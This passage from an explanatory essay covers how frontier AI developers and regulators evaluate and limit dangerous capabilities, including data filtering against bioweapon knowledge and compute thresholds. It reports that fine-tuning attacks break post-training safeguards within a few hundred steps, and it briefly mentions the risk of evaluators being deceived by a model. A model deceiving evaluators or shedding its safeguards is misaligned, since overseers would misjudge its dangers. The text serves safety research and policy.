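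Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Until February 2026, its policy called for reassessing a model once its effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. This approach is more flexible, which is sensible if fixed tests soon become too easy. But it is harder for outsiders to enforce, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

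In Europe, the main standard is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that the methods must match what potential misusers could do. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists what evaluators should have, including versions of the model with few safeguards where appropriate, enough computing power and staff, and a recommended minimum of twenty working days before release. Independent evaluators should normally test each new frontier model too. The European Commission's power to enforce these standards was due to begin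 in August 2026.

A "state of the art" standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, but it is hard to tell whether a company has met it unless the company describes its elicitation in detail. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to a million dollars for each failure to follow it. A company that promises strong elicitation in its framework is therefore legally bound to carry it out, but this may tempt companies to promise less.

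### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If predicting a certain kind of text rewards a dangerous ability, developers can try to remove that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used another language model to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

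On the standard four-option multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together, and compared the probability it gave to each. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on general tests showed no clear loss.

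The filtered models were also unusually hard to retrain, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of them quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. This difference makes sense if these safeguards mostly suppress an ability that prediction has already built. Filtering instead prevents training from rewarding the ability.

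Filtering doesn't remove a model's general competence to use the missing knowledge, because the model learns to read and reason from the rest of its data. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting the model's processing of such material, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right documents could read them without a model, so a model that needs them adds less danger. This is less reassuring for a highly capable model, which might combine a hundred papers in ways that person couldn't.

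The researchers' attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a lack of computing power wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but a lack of good data might. The documents and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The models were small, though, and couldn't act as agents, so these results don't show how well filtering would work in a model that could infer some of the missing facts.

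Partially filtering training data may do very little. OpenAI removed hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't have its biology data halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. One likely reason is that a fact found in a thousand documents is still in about five hundred after such a cut, which is plenty for a large model to learn it.

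Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, predicts DNA sequences letter by letter. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data and found that it predicted such genomes poorly. It still learned a great deal about how genes work from other organisms. When Black and colleagues later fine-tuned it on viruses that infect people, it also became better at predicting viruses that it hadn't seen. Excluding data from an open model's training therefore makes misuse harder, but anyone who has the missing sequences can undo part of the effect by fine-tuning the model on them.

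O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Filtering to make models less toxic has had less durable results, perhaps because a model can be toxic without any special knowledge. Filtering may work even less well for cyberattack skills. If Mythos Preview's skill came from general ability with code, a developer could remove it only by removing much of what makes the model useful.

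### How much suspicion is reasonable

One could object that this reasoning justifies unlimited suspicion, because no test result would ever be enough. If neither a model's purpose nor its failures can rule out dangerous capabilities, the maker of a spelling checker would have to test whether it can help with biological weapons, fine-tune it, test it again, and repeat the process whenever anyone invents a better method.

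An evaluation only has to show that a model is safe against particular people with particular resources for a limited time. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes using "bounding adversaries", testers who are at least as dangerous as the users a developer can't trust. If skilled testers with a million dollars and the company's own training software can't get a model to do something, a less skilled group with a tenth of the money probably can't either. The developer repeats the test as conditions change. This method works less well for open models, because no team can stand in for everything researchers worldwide might invent later, so developers need larger safety margins before releasing them.

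The cost can also be modest. METR (2024) designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars. For a model that costs $500 million to train, $5 million of testing adds 1%. A company can save more by testing in stages. Under the policy of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, a model counts as safe on a given danger if it scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have already found to be clearly below the threshold. This shortcut depends on the benchmarks tracking the danger, but it avoids an expensive investigation of most weak models.

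Legal thresholds exclude the spelling checker altogether. The EU's safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a spelling checker with 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text needs

6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is more than a million times below the European threshold. A model that small could hardly plan an attack, whatever its training objective might reward in principle.

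Lists of known dangers may omit an ability that nobody thought to test for. METR (2025) includes open-ended testing in its example framework for this reason, alongside fixed points in development that trigger light or full evaluations. Thresholds based on computing power can miss a specialised model that has learned a great deal about a dangerous subject with far less computation than a large chatbot uses. By the same rule of thumb, Evo 2's 40 billion parameters and roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA come to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. A developer deciding how thoroughly to test such a model would learn more from the contents of its training data than from its size or stated purpose.
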